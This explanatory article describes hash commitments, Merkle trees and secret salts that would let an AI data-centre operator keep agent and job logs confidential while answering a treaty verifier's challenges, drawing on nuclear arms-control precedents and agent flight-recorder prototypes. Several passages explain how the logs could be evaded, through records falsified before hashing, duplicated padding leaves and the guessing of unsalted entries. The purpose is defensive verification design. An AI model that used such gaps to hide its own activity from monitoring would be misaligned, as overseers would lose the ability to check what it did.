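# Hash commitments with challenge-based opening for confidential AI activity logs

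## What the scheme is for and how it works

Hash commitments with challenge-based opening let the operator of an AI data centre keep its activity log secret while remaining accountable for its contents. The operator records what its agents and computing jobs do, keeps the records, and gives the verifier, the party that checks compliance, only short cryptographic fingerprints of them. The verifier can later name particular entries, and the operator must produce those records and no others. Because the verifier already has the fingerprints, the operator cannot rewrite a requested entry undetected. The scheme's hardest use would be in an international agreement restricting AI research, between states that do not trust each other. No such agreement is in force, and the scheme exists only as proposals, prototypes and calculations.

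The verifier of such an agreement would like to read an agent's full transcripts, because only their contents show whether the agent was working on a new training method or a payroll program. But the same transcripts may hold the operator's source code, a customer's medical files or the plans of a military system. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the operator is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules covertly. It also assumes that the verifier is a rival government working with its own companies to steal trained models, code and training data. Under these assumptions, a written assurance from the operator is worthless to the verifier, and the operator would not allow the verifier free access to the transcripts.

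### Why agent and job records matter

An agreement that only counted chips would miss much of what it set out to stop, because AI also improves through better algorithms and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), also from MIRI, cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a common AI chip. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. Inside a large declared data centre, an experiment on that scale would use a negligible share of the electricity.

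Few people can currently advance frontier AI, plausibly tens of thousands by Scher's estimate, and inspectors can interview them. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force, which would change what there is to inspect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. They also work in text, including prompts, tool calls, code and results. If the operator logs all of it, the log is the closest substitute for interviews that the verifier will get. Cankaya also concludes that verifiers need detailed evidence, down to the individual workload, because totals such as the computing power spent on training a model reveal little about whether an approved model did forbidden work.

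Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms for verifying research restrictions. Eight target covert projects (whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants), twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves, five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. One of the twelve, "Recordkeeping and disclosure on request", would require high-risk organisations to keep an auditable record of important activities, including meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads, and to hand over selected records when inspectors ask. Inspectors could compare the records with what they can observe themselves, such as product releases. The precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires states to declare relevant activities and give inspectors access to facility records. Scher also mentions a variant in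 which a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code is kept for later audit.

Scher's catalogue ranks the mechanisms in each group by an informal weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and recordkeeping without commitments comes tenth of twelve. It is easier to introduce than resident auditors and likely more palatable, but it provides weaker evidence. One reason is that an organisation can edit its old records after receiving a request for them. Commitments remove that weakness. They could also help with the automated screening of everything that AI models read and write, which Scher rates among the most valuable mechanisms. AI companies already screen their own traffic for prohibited uses. Scher thinks it would be only slightly difficult to add AI research to the list, but much harder to prove to outsiders that the screening covers everything.

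The scheme does not help with data centres that the verifier does not know about, because the logs cover only declared activity. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge of all.

### The four building blocks

A hash function turns an input of any length, from a single word to a year of agent transcripts, into a short string of fixed length called a hash, often 256 bits (64 hexadecimal characters). The same input always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody can recover an unpredictable input from its hash or find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who holds only the hash can therefore check whether a document they are later shown is identical to the original.

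A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of information without revealing it. It must be binding, so that the party that made it cannot later produce different information that matches the value, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the information from the value. An opaque sealed envelope left on a table between two negotiators does roughly the same job. A hash works well for binding, but whether it hides the information depends on what was hashed.

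If a record can only contain "training" or "inference" (running a finished model), the verifier can guess which it is by hashing both words and seeing which result matches the record's hash. To prevent this, the operator hashes each record together with a salt, a long secret random string that anyone guessing the record would also have to guess. The operator uses a fresh salt for each record and reveals it only when opening that record.

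A Merkle tree combines any number of commitments into one. Its leaves are the salted hashes of the records. The operator joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any record would change its leaf, every hash above it, and the root. To show that a record belongs under a given root, the operator needs to supply only the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. This short list of hashes is called an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing about the contents of the other records because they were salted before hashing.

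### One job from start to finish

In a hypothetical job, an AI agent uses 64 chips between 02:10 and 05:40 on 14 March to adapt an approved model to a bank's customer-service calls. The job is legal, but neither the bank nor the operator wants a foreign government to read its record, which contains the time, the chips used, the model's name, the agent's commands and a pointer to the bank's data.

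When the job ends, the operator's software writes the record in an agreed format, draws a random salt, and hashes the two together. The hash becomes leaf number 612,407 of, say, a million in that day's tree. At midnight the operator computes the root and publishes it, or delivers it to the verifier in a way that neither side can later dispute. The verifier now holds only one 64-character string for 14 March. The operator must keep the million records and their salts for as long as the agreement allows challenges.

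Some weeks later the verifier issues its challenges for March, up to an agreed quota. It may draw entry numbers at random or, if the operator has supplied a manifest (a list of labels saying what sort of activity each commitment covers), target a particular kind of entry. If number 612,407 is chosen, the operator must open it by producing the record, the salt and the inclusion proof. For a tree of a million leaves, the proof is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The checker hashes the record and salt, combines the result with the 20 hashes in order, and compares the outcome with the root from 14 March. If they match, this is the record that the operator committed to that night. The checker examines what the record contains, and whether the agreement permits it, only after this match. In ordinary auditing the verifier would do the checking. Between rival states, Cankaya's draft has it done in a sealed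 evaluation environment, an isolated computing room at the operator's site from which only an agreed verdict leaves, so that the bank's data never reach the verifier.

Suppose that the 64 chips had really been testing a forbidden training method. If the record describes the test truthfully, opening it exposes the operator. If the operator swaps in a harmless record after the challenge arrives, the hashes do not match. If it refuses to open the entry or says the file is lost, Cankaya's draft treats the missing record as a failed challenge. The operator's only remaining option is to have falsified the log on the night of the test, either by writing the harmless version before hashing it or by logging nothing. Hashes cannot detect either, because a matching hash proves only that a record has not changed since the commitment. Checking whether the record was true when the operator wrote it takes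 evidence from outside the log, such as network taps that hash the data centre's traffic independently.

Cankaya's draft describes the most similar published protocol for AI, but its verifier's taps send the verifier a steady stream of the signed hashes themselves. The draft mentions tree roots only in a question to readers, as a possible extra safeguard against an operator that drops messages on their way to the verifier.

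### The arms-control precedent

Nuclear negotiators faced the same conflict decades ago. In June 1995 the United States gave Russia a draft agreement on the confidential exchange of data about warhead and material stockpiles, and Russia declined to discuss it. To get round this refusal, *Stockpile declarations* (Fetter, 2003) proposed that the two states exchange complete, itemised, encrypted declarations early on and hand over the keys in stages, first for the totals, then for the totals by weapon type and facility, and later for a sample of individual items. If a small random sample proved accurate, each side could gain confidence in the whole declaration while most of it stayed encrypted.

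Two years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences worked the idea out in detail. *Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a chapter of the committee's study, describes the deadlock as a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma, in which states will not exchange data without trust and cannot build trust without exchanging data. The committee's declaration has one record per weapon, giving its serial number, type, date of assembly, location and status. Each record also includes a large field of random characters, a "nonce", which serves as the salt and keeps anyone from guessing the record from its hash. The declaring state hands over a separate hash for each record. The inspecting state picks a hash, asks for the record behind it, recomputes the hash, and then checks that the weapon is at the recorded location. The committee compared the arrangement to a sealed bid, except that the auctioneer can open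 the envelope only with the bidder's cooperation. Because the number of hashes reveals the number of weapons, the committee suggested adding dummy records if a state wanted to hide the total. An operator could do the same to hide how busy its data centre was.

Like Fetter, the study offered encryption as an alternative to hashing. Hashing looks like the better choice for AI logs, because a rival that holds encrypted records can read them if the key leaks or the cipher is broken, whereas a hash is too short to contain the record in any form.

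The committee illustrated sampling with an example from missile inspections. A state declares 500 missiles with four warheads each and secretly puts eight on 100 of them. Inspectors who open ten missiles at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. The example favours the inspectors because a fifth of the missiles are in violation. A forbidden research programme might account for a far smaller share of a data centre's entries.

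*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) presents the fullest design and credits the 2005 study with suggesting that cryptography could help. It uses the case of North Korea, from which the United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites and stocks at the outset of any deal. In North Korea's view, such a declaration would leave the Americans with a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats would arrive with a single hash of 256 or 512 bits on a piece of paper, which would bind their government to a full declaration without revealing its contents.

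The hash is the root of a Merkle tree. Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over North Korea, from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point at every minute of latitude and longitude. Each of the 151,200 points (7 × 6 × 60 × 60) has its own leaf. A point's coordinates, written in binary, give 18 digits, which determine whether to go left or right at each fork between the root and that point's leaf. North Korea probably has 100 to 200 sites to declare. All the other leaves commit to the statement that nothing is there, and from outside they look the same as the leaves for declared sites.

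The empty leaves make it possible to test the declaration for gaps. Suppose American intelligence suspects a site that North Korea has not yet revealed. The United States names the coordinates, and North Korea opens the leaf for that location. If the leaf lists the site, both sides wait for an inspection in due course. If the leaf is empty, a special inspection follows. North Korea cannot add the site after the United States asks about it, so it has a reason to declare every site at the start.

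Each declared site's leaf hides a message with two layers. The outer message contains a random number from the host, which serves as the salt, and another from the inspectors, which proves that the host made a new commitment after the inspectors issued that number. It also contains the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads and missiles at the site and the quantities and composition of its uranium and plutonium. It needs its own salt because a count of warheads is easy to guess. With this structure, the host can reveal that a place is a storage site in one round of talks and reveal what it stores in a later one. A job record could use the same structure, with times and chip counts in the outer layer and code and data in the inner one.

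The state then releases its declaration site by site as diplomacy progresses. In the example, North Korea first agrees to freeze production and not to move stocks between sites, and American inspectors visit each site as it is opened and tag what they find. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides may disagree over who chooses the order. American confidence would grow faster if inspectors picked sites at random, but North Korea might prefer to set the order itself, starting with sites the Americans already know. For recurring declarations, they suggest that the state sign each period's commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which would bind the state to all its earlier commitments.

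The 2005 study gave SHA-1 as its example of a sound hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A state that can do this with its own records can commit to one version and open another. Philippe and colleagues therefore propose that each side nominate a hash function it trusts and that the parties combine them so that the result is sound if at least one of the functions is.

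The cryptography carries over to AI logs almost unchanged, but the grid carries over only in part, if at all. A country has a fixed number of places, so a blank entry can declare that there is nothing to report at a place, but nothing fixes in advance how many actions an agent will take. The nearest equivalent would be a leaf for every chip in every hour, which suits scheduled jobs better than tool calls. The inspections carry over worst. An inspector can visit a warhead store and count the warheads, but a finished computing job leaves only records and perhaps the possibility of running the computation again. North Korea's declaration was also to be fully opened by the end of the process, while an operator's log would stay almost entirely closed for good.

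### Where things stand in late 2026

The AI version is still at the stage of drafts and small prototypes. Cankaya published the system overview so that specialists would find its mistakes, and it leaves basic questions open, such as where the verifier's end of the system would physically be. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the network taps the system relies on, but none has been built yet.

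The logging half is further along because companies want it for their own reasons. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a working prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python. It turns each agent action into a record, collects the records in Merkle trees, and lets the operator disclose single records to an auditor. In their tests it added about 48 microseconds per action, so speed is not the obstacle. *Right to History* (2026) describes another Merkle-tree log of agent actions, modeled on the public logs that already protect website certificates. But Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder for disputes between companies and excluded completeness from their goals. The recorder protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all of them do, and this guarantee is the part most in doubt between hostile states.

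IFP, a US policy institute, reported in 2026 that by optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes. IFP also points out that states often would not sign nuclear arms control agreements until they could verify them, which is a reason to build the verification tools before anyone has agreed on the rules.

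Governments have made little progress on the rules either. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September without reaching a binding AI agreement, though the two sides agreed to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Researchers from both countries have, however, worked together on *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), a paper dated 24 November that examines the possibilities and limits of joint verification. Four days later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026) reported a new understanding between the two presidents on human involvement in military decisions. Neither government has explained how it will work.

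## Building the hash tree over activity records

The parties must agree on what counts as one record before the operator can hash anything. A record could be a single tool call (an agent runs a command, reads a file or queries a database), an agent's whole transcript, or a computing job as defined in the data centre's scheduling software. Designers of agent logs tend to pick the smallest unit. The systems described by Bindschaedler and colleagues and in *Right to History* both write one record per agent action. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a system, still under construction, that writes one for every tool call it permits or blocks. The choice of unit determines how much each opening reveals, but the steps from record to root are the same for any unit.

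### Turning a record into bytes

A record needs a fixed list of fields, or the operator could omit inconvenient ones. For each action, Bindschaedler and colleagues store what the model proposed to do, which guardrails evaluated it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the code it had loaded, and which other agent asked for the work. They leave out the model's reasoning, partly because it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns. The parties to an agreement restricting AI research would probably want it included, since the reasoning may be the only place where an agent states an experiment's purpose.

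The same design keeps bulky material out of the record, which has a fixed size and contains only a hash of the full content. The operator stores that content separately. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) favors fixed sizes partly for privacy, because an unusually large record may reveal that it concerns medical images. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a similar separation so that old content can be erased while the log remains verifiable. That helps a company with data-protection duties, but it would be a loophole in a treaty log, because nobody can fully open a record whose content is gone. The agreement would have to forbid erasure for as long as it allows challenges.

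Hash functions work on bytes, and software can encode the same record as bytes in many ways. If an update makes the operator's logger put "model" before "chips" instead of after it, the hash changes completely even though the record means the same thing. This is a serious problem between hostile states, because an innocent mismatch looks exactly like tampering.

One remedy is canonical serialisation, a set of rules that gives every record a single written form. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, wrote such rules for JSON, a common text format for structured data. The rules remove spaces between elements, sort the field names, forbid duplicate names and allow only one way of writing each number. Even under these rules, whole numbers are only safe up to 9,007,199,254,740,991, and Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing larger ones as text. A timestamp in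 nanoseconds since 1970, the format *Right to History* uses, is now about 200 times that limit. An "ö" stored as one character also hashes differently from an "ö" stored as an "o" plus two dots, though they look identical on screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid JSON for reasons like these and use a deterministic version of CBOR, a binary format.

Another remedy is never to rewrite the record. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for digital credentials, has the issuer encode each item once and hash the encoded text. Whoever checks the item later hashes that same text. It is also safer for an operator answering challenges to keep the exact bytes and hand those over. Canonical rules still matter where two machines, such as the operator's logger and a verifier's network tap, must arrive at the same hash independently. They also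 block a trick in which a record gives the "model" field twice, once with an approved model and once with a forbidden one, so that two programs may read it differently.

Different records must also produce different bytes, a condition that Kao's security proof depends on. If the logger just joined its fields together, agent 7 using 12 chips and agent 71 using 2 chips would both become "712". The operator could commit to that string and decide later which of the two records to claim it represents.

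### Leaves and nodes

With the bytes settled, two formulas define the whole tree:

```
leaf = H(0x00 || salt || record)
node = H(0x01 || left || right)
```

H is a hash function with a 32-byte output, such as SHA-256. The symbol || means "followed by", and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The salt, which stops anyone from guessing the record, should have a fixed length, say 32 bytes. If its length could vary, the operator could later move the boundary between salt and record so that the same bytes opened as a different record.

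*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log kept by an untrusted machine, and auditors who challenge the machine to prove that the log still holds particular events. Its tree puts a 0 in front of each event and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies essentially the same tree for the public logs of website certificates. Those logs need no salt because certificates are public. A salted leaf is just one of their leaves with the salt at the start of the entry, so software written for certificate logs should work without modification for building the salted tree.

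The prefixes prevent an attacker from passing off an inner node as a record. Without them, software computes leaves and inner nodes in the same way. An inner node is the hash of two 32-byte hashes side by side, so anyone who can pass those 64 bytes off as a record has a valid proof for a record that nobody logged. Bitcoin's tree has no prefixes. *Revisiting Bitcoin’s Merkle Tree Security* describes how an attacker could use this to forge proofs against Core Chain, a blockchain that relied on Bitcoin's tree and had more than $500 million at risk when the researchers reported the flaw in March 2024. The same forgery would be harder in an activity log with a strict record format, since random bytes rarely look like a well-formed record. The prefix adds one byte to each hash's input and rules out the forgery, as long as the hash function is sound.

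A different problem arises when a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes. One hash is left without a partner, and Bitcoin pairs it with a copy of itself. Voight (2012) pointed out in *Full Disclosure* that the lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c then have the same root. The mistake is easy to repeat. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities*, a variant of the bug reappeared in Bitcoin's main software in 2016, and developers found and fixed another in 2023.

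Copying leaves to fill the hash tree would make the number of records in an activity log uncertain. Suppose an operator logs 600,000 records and fills the tree up to the next power of two, 1,048,576, with copies of the last one. The same root would be valid for either count. If the operator declares the larger one, 43 per cent of randomly drawn challenges will land on copies of a single harmless record. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues duplicates the last leaf whenever the count is not a power of two, so it would do this for every 100-event batch in their cost estimates. Their records carry serial numbers, so a verifier who opened two copies would notice the duplication, but the root alone does not establish the count.

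Laurie and colleagues avoid copies. They split a list of records at the largest power of two below its length, then split each part in the same way. Seven records become four and three, and the three become two and one, so the last record's hash sits one level higher in the tree than the others. The number of records determines the shape of the tree, and certificate logs sign that number together with the root. An operator should publish both the number and the root.

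### Opening one record out of eight

This example uses a log with eight records, r1 to r8, in which the verifier challenges r5. L1 to L8 are the leaves, and N5-6, for instance, is the node above L5 and L6. Asterisks mark the hashes in the inclusion proof.

```
                         root
                  /                \
             N1-4*                  N5-8
            /     \                /     \
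        N1-2      N3-4         N5-6      N7-8*
        /  \      /  \         /  \      /  \
      L1    L2  L3    L4     L5   L6*  L7    L8
      |     |   |     |      |    |    |     |
      r1    r2  r3    r4     r5   r6   r7    r8
```

The operator hands over r5, its salt and three hashes: L6, N7-8 and N1-4. The checker computes the rest:

```
L5    = H(0x00 || salt5 || r5)
N5-6  = H(0x01 || L5    || L6)
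N5-8  = H(0x01 || N5-6  || N7-8)
root  = H(0x01 || N1-4  || N5-8)
```

If the last line equals the published root, r5 is the record that the operator committed to in fifth place. The checker's own hash goes on the left in the first two joins and on the right in the last. The checker should work out these sides from the entry number, not take them from the operator. Counting from zero, the fifth record has number 4, or 100 in binary. Reading the digits from the right, each 0 means the checker's own hash goes on the left, and each 1 means it goes on the right. If the operator answers the challenge with r3, a genuine but harmless record, the check fails because r3 has number 010 in binary. Its hashes need a different order, so joining them in the order for record 5 gives the wrong root.

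Every doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one record in a day's tree of a million needs 20 hashes (2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576). With a billion records, it would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The 448-byte proofs that *Right to History* reports for 10,000 entries fit the same rule, with 14 hashes. Under the splitting rule of Laurie and colleagues, the last 64 entries in a tree of exactly a million need only 12 hashes each. The operator computes 999,999 nodes on top of the million leaves, and storing every hash takes 64 megabytes for the day.

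### How much one leaf should cover

The remaining choice is how much activity each leaf should cover. For example, a data centre might run 10,000 agent transcripts a day, each with 1,000 actions, and store eight fields for every action.

With one leaf per transcript, the tree has 10,000 leaves, and opening a leaf reveals the whole transcript. If the AI read a customer's medical file in action 412, an operator challenged on that transcript has to produce the file along with the other 999 actions or fail the challenge. The operator will therefore bargain for a very low challenge quota, and may be justified in doing so.

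Using one leaf per action gives 10 million leaves and proofs of 24 hashes, and it lets the operator open action 411 while leaving 412 closed. But a single action seldom reveals its purpose. A command that starts a script called "run_eval" could belong to a forbidden experiment or to the tests for a payroll program, and a verifier who draws actions at random will mostly see similarly ambiguous fragments. Using one leaf per field gives 80 million leaves and even smaller fragments. Racioppi splits records selectively, committing separately to the sensitive values inside a tool call so that the rest of the record can stay readable.

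The extra size is tolerable, since eighty million leaves, each with its own 32-byte salt, come to about 5 gigabytes a day. Loss of context is a stronger argument against small leaves, because a verifier that cannot tell research from routine work gains little from an opening, however narrow and easy it is.

A nested tree is a good compromise. The outer tree has one leaf per transcript. The record behind each leaf is a short header containing the agent, the model, the times, the chips, the number of actions and the root of an inner tree. The inner tree has one leaf per action, and each action's record contains the root of a small tree over its fields. The operator can open the header alone, the header and one action, a single field of that action, or the whole transcript. If action 411 looks odd, the verifier can ask for the actions around it. A proof for one field takes 14 hashes in the outer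 tree, 10 in the inner tree and 3 in the smallest, for a total of 27, the same as in a single tree over 80 million fields. The header should include the number of actions because that number determines the inner tree's shape, and therefore which leaf is action 411.

Philippe and colleagues gave each nuclear site a two-layer declaration for the same reason. Digital credentials already nest items this way. Fett and colleagues show how an issuer can commit to a person's address as one block or to the street, town, region and country separately. An issuer can also hide a whole list, such as a person's nationalities, behind an outer item, so that nobody learns the list exists until the holder opens that item. An inner item cannot be checked without the outer one. This is useful for an activity log because no action could then appear without its header.

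In the standard, the issuer decides which parts the holder can open separately. A treaty should not leave that decision to the operator, who could bundle a suspicious job with something truly secret and then argue that the bundle is too sensitive to open. The treaty would have to specify the tree's levels and the fields at each level.

### Chain, list or tree

A tree is not the only way to commit to many records. Several agent loggers use a hash chain, in which each new value is the hash of the previous value and the new record:

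```
C(i) = H(C(i-1) || record i)
```

In a hash chain, each record is hashed together with the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every record. *aiAuthZ* uses a chain, and Racioppi and Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a chain with trees over batches of records. Chains are simple and fix the order of events as they happen, but proving that one record belongs to the log is slow because the checker has to follow every link from that record to the end. In Crosby and Wallach's log of 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event was included took about 3 kilobytes with a tree, while a chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

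The operator could also skip both structures and give the verifier every leaf as a flat list, as the 2005 *Nuclear Weapons* study proposed for warheads. For a day with a million salted records and 32-byte hashes, the three options compare as follows.

| Structure | What the verifier holds in advance | Extra data for one opening | What the verifier learns about other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | 32 bytes | About 500,000 hashes on average (16 MB) | The salted hash of every later entry, and how many there are |
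| Flat list | A million hashes (32 MB) | None | The number of entries, from the start |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes and the number of entries | 20 hashes (640 bytes) | The number of entries, and 20 hashes |

The row for the chain assumes that the operator chains the salted hashes. If it chained the records themselves, as in the formula above, opening one record would require revealing every later record in full, which would defeat the scheme's purpose. Even with salted hashes, a challenge to an early record gives the verifier nearly the whole list of hashes, which a flat list would have provided from the start.

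The tree reduces a day's activity to one short value and a count, which two governments can print, sign and file in a treaty archive. This is a better argument for the tree than the size of the flat list. A data centre can easily send a 32-megabyte list each day, and a verifier who opened 50,000 entries from the tree would receive just as much data in proofs.

Crosby and Wallach also show that each inner node can carry a summary of everything below it, which neither a list nor a chain offers. In their banking example the summary is the largest transaction, so the bank can list every transaction above a given amount and prove that it has left none out. An operator could do the same with chip-hours. If the verifier asks for every job above 10,000 chip-hours, the operator can leave closed any branch with a lower maximum. However, each proof then reveals summaries as well as hashes, and at the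 lowest level the summary is the neighbouring job's own chip-hours. Crosby and Wallach could also assume that clients labelled the events honestly, whereas in a treaty log the operator would be labelling its own jobs.

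## How short or predictable entries are guessed, and how salts prevent it

Anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker can recover a predictable record by guessing it, even though nobody can reverse a sound hash function. The attacker lists every plausible record, hashes each one in the agreed format, and looks for a match. Different records practically never share a hash, so a match identifies the record. Many entries in an AI activity log are predictable enough to guess. A job record, for example, may be a short form with a few fields, and the verifier knows the form because the agreement defines it. Canonical serialisation makes guessing easier still because it fixes the spacing and the order of the fields, so the attacker has to guess only the content.

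### How long guessing takes

Suppose that a job record gives the project, the user, the type of job, the number of chips and the second the job started. The data centre has 200 projects, 1,000 users and 10 job types, and its scheduler allocates chips in 500 different amounts. The verifier may know the possible values from intelligence work or from records the operator has already opened. If it also knows when the job started, perhaps from a jump in the site's power draw, it has a billion possible records to check. If it knows only the day, each of those has 86,400 possible start times.

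```
start time known:     200 × 1,000 × 10 × 500  =  10^9
only the day known:   10^9 × 86,400           =  8.64 × 10^13
```

Password crackers do the same kind of guessing, so benchmarks exist for it. In Specops' March 2026 comparison, *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, the RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computes 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. The H200, an AI chip that costs about ten times as much, computes 15.1 billion. At the RTX 5090's speed, trying every candidate takes the following times.

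| What the verifier has to guess | Candidates | One RTX 5090 | 1,000 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project, user, job type and chips | 10^9 | 0.04 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| The same, plus the starting second | 8.64 × 10^13 | 52 minutes | 3 seconds |
| The same, plus the second at which the job ended | 3.7 × 10^18 | 4.3 years | 37 hours |

The benchmark is for short inputs. SHA-256 processes input in 64-byte blocks, so hashing a 200-byte record would take about four times as long, which hardly matters to a state with its own AI data centres. The verifier can also check each guess against every unsalted hash it holds. If the operator had delivered the day's million leaves as a flat list, the same 52-minute search would reveal every job of this form on the list.

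Single fields, which have their own leaves in the nested tree, are even easier to guess. Without salts, the verifier could find a chip count in at most 500 guesses, and a yes-or-no field, such as whether a human approved the action, in at most two. A whole agent transcript is usually too long to guess, but the verifier could still test whether the file behind an unsalted hash is identical to one it already has, such as a published dataset or a stolen piece of code.

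### One opening exposes the neighbours

A verifier that holds only the root can do little to test a guess about a single record, because the root depends on every record of the day. The first opening gives it hashes that depend on fewer records. To open r5 in the eight-record log above, the operator hands over r5 and the hashes L6, N7-8 and N1-4. Without salts, L6 is the hash of r6 with a prefix, so the verifier can test its billion candidates for r6 against L6, even though it never challenged r6.

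The other two hashes offer more protection, because each covers several records that the verifier must guess together. N7-8 covers two records, which leaves 10^18 possible pairs if the verifier knows both starting times. A thousand RTX 5090s could try them all within a day. If r7 and r8 come from the same user on the same project, as neighbouring records often do, only 5 × 10^12 pairs remain, and one card could try them all in a few minutes. N1-4 covers four records, which have too many possible combinations to try unless the records are very similar.

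Each opening in an unsalted tree can therefore reveal a second record that does not count towards the challenge quota. An operator that opened 50,000 entries could expose up to 50,000 more. Salting only the sensitive records would be a poor remedy, because the verifier could guess all the others and identify the sensitive ones by elimination.

### Taxis and phone numbers

In 2014 New York City answered a public records request by releasing data on more than 173 million taxi trips, including the places and times of pickup and drop-off. The city had replaced each taxi's number and each driver's licence number with hashes made by MD5, an old hash function. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan looked into one driver who seemed to be doing an unusually large amount of business. According to FlowingData's *lessons from improperly anonymized taxi logs* (2014), the driver's coded ID was the MD5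 hash of "0". The entry was a data-collection error, but it showed that the city had hashed the numbers with nothing added.

Pandurangan then de-anonymised the whole dataset in less than two hours, according to Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014). The attack is now a student exercise, and Northeastern University's *Breaking anonymized data* puts the computing time at under three minutes on a laptop. The number of trips barely affected the work, because the attacker needs to hash each valid licence number only once. The city's taxi commission has withdrawn the old files and now publishes the trips without the hashed numbers and with rough zones instead of exact coordinates.

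The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the lack of salts. A reader commented that salts would only have slowed the attack, which is true of public salts. Password databases usually store each salt next to its hash. An attacker who has the salts must search for each password separately, but searching a few million licence numbers is still quick. A commitment's salt must therefore stay secret until the operator opens the record.

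Hashing protects phone numbers no better. A North American number has ten digits, so there are at most ten billion, and one RTX 5090 could hash them all with SHA-256 in about 0.4 seconds.

### Rules for salts

Fett and colleagues recommend at least 128 random bits for each salt in SD-JWT, their internet standard for digital credentials. A verifier who has guessed a record correctly still needs the salt to confirm the guess, and a 128-bit salt has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Bitcoin-mining chips, the fastest hashing hardware, compute about 200 trillion hashes a second. A million of them would need about 54 billion years to try every salt.

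This protection depends on how the operator generates the salts. They must come from a cryptographic random number generator, because an attacker can guess a timestamp or a counter. Every leaf needs its own salt, as does every field that the operator may open separately. If the operator used one salt for the whole day, the first opening would reveal it, and the verifier could then guess the other records as if they were unsalted. Shared salts leak information even before any opening, because identical values have identical hashes. A verifier with a list of field hashes could see that one model name appears in 70 per cent of the day's jobs, and probably guess which model it is.

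Opening one record never requires the salt of another, because the inclusion proof contains only hashes.

### Digital credentials as a worked specification

SD-JWT has an issuer, such as a government office, that signs a set of facts about a person. The person, called the holder, can later show some of these facts to somebody else and keep the rest hidden. For each fact, the issuer makes a short list of the salt, the name of the fact and its value, encodes the list as text, and hashes the text:

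```
item   = [salt, "phone_number_verified", true]
digest = SHA-256(encoded item)
```

The issuer signs the digests and gives the holder the items. In the main example, a fictional John Doe has a credential with ten hidden items and shows four of them (a first name, a surname, an address and one of two nationalities). The recipient hashes each item and checks that the result is among the signed digests. The other six stay hidden, including a date of birth, which has about 36,500 plausible values over a century, and the "phone number verified" field, which has two. Without salts, the recipient could quickly find both by hashing every plausible value. With salts, the recipient cannot tell which of the remaining digests belongs to which fact, because the name of each fact is part of the hashed text.

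The number of digests can still reveal information. If a credential contains a membership number only for people who belong to a group, an extra digest reveals that the person is a member. Fett and colleagues therefore let the issuer add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no item. In one of their examples, a credential has a list of six items about a person and another of four items about the person's address. Adding two decoys to the first list and four to the second brings both to eight.

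An activity log could copy the salted items directly, but decoys would be dangerous because nobody can open them. An operator could call any embarrassing entry a decoy and refuse to open it. A log that needs padding should instead use dummy records, as the 2005 *Nuclear Weapons* study suggested for warheads. A dummy record has a salt and a leaf like any other, and the operator can open it to show a statement that nothing happened. Shuffling is also unsuitable. The standard requires the issuer to hide the original order of the facts, but the log needs fixed positions so that a verifier who challenges entry 612,407 receives that entry.

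The biggest difference between credentials and activity logs is whether the issuer is trusted. Fett and colleagues recommend a hash function that resists collisions (two different inputs with the same hash) but do not consider this essential for credentials, because a collision would help only a dishonest issuer, who could sign one digest and later claim either of two facts. In an activity log, the operator is both issuer and holder, and the verifier suspects it, so collision resistance is essential.

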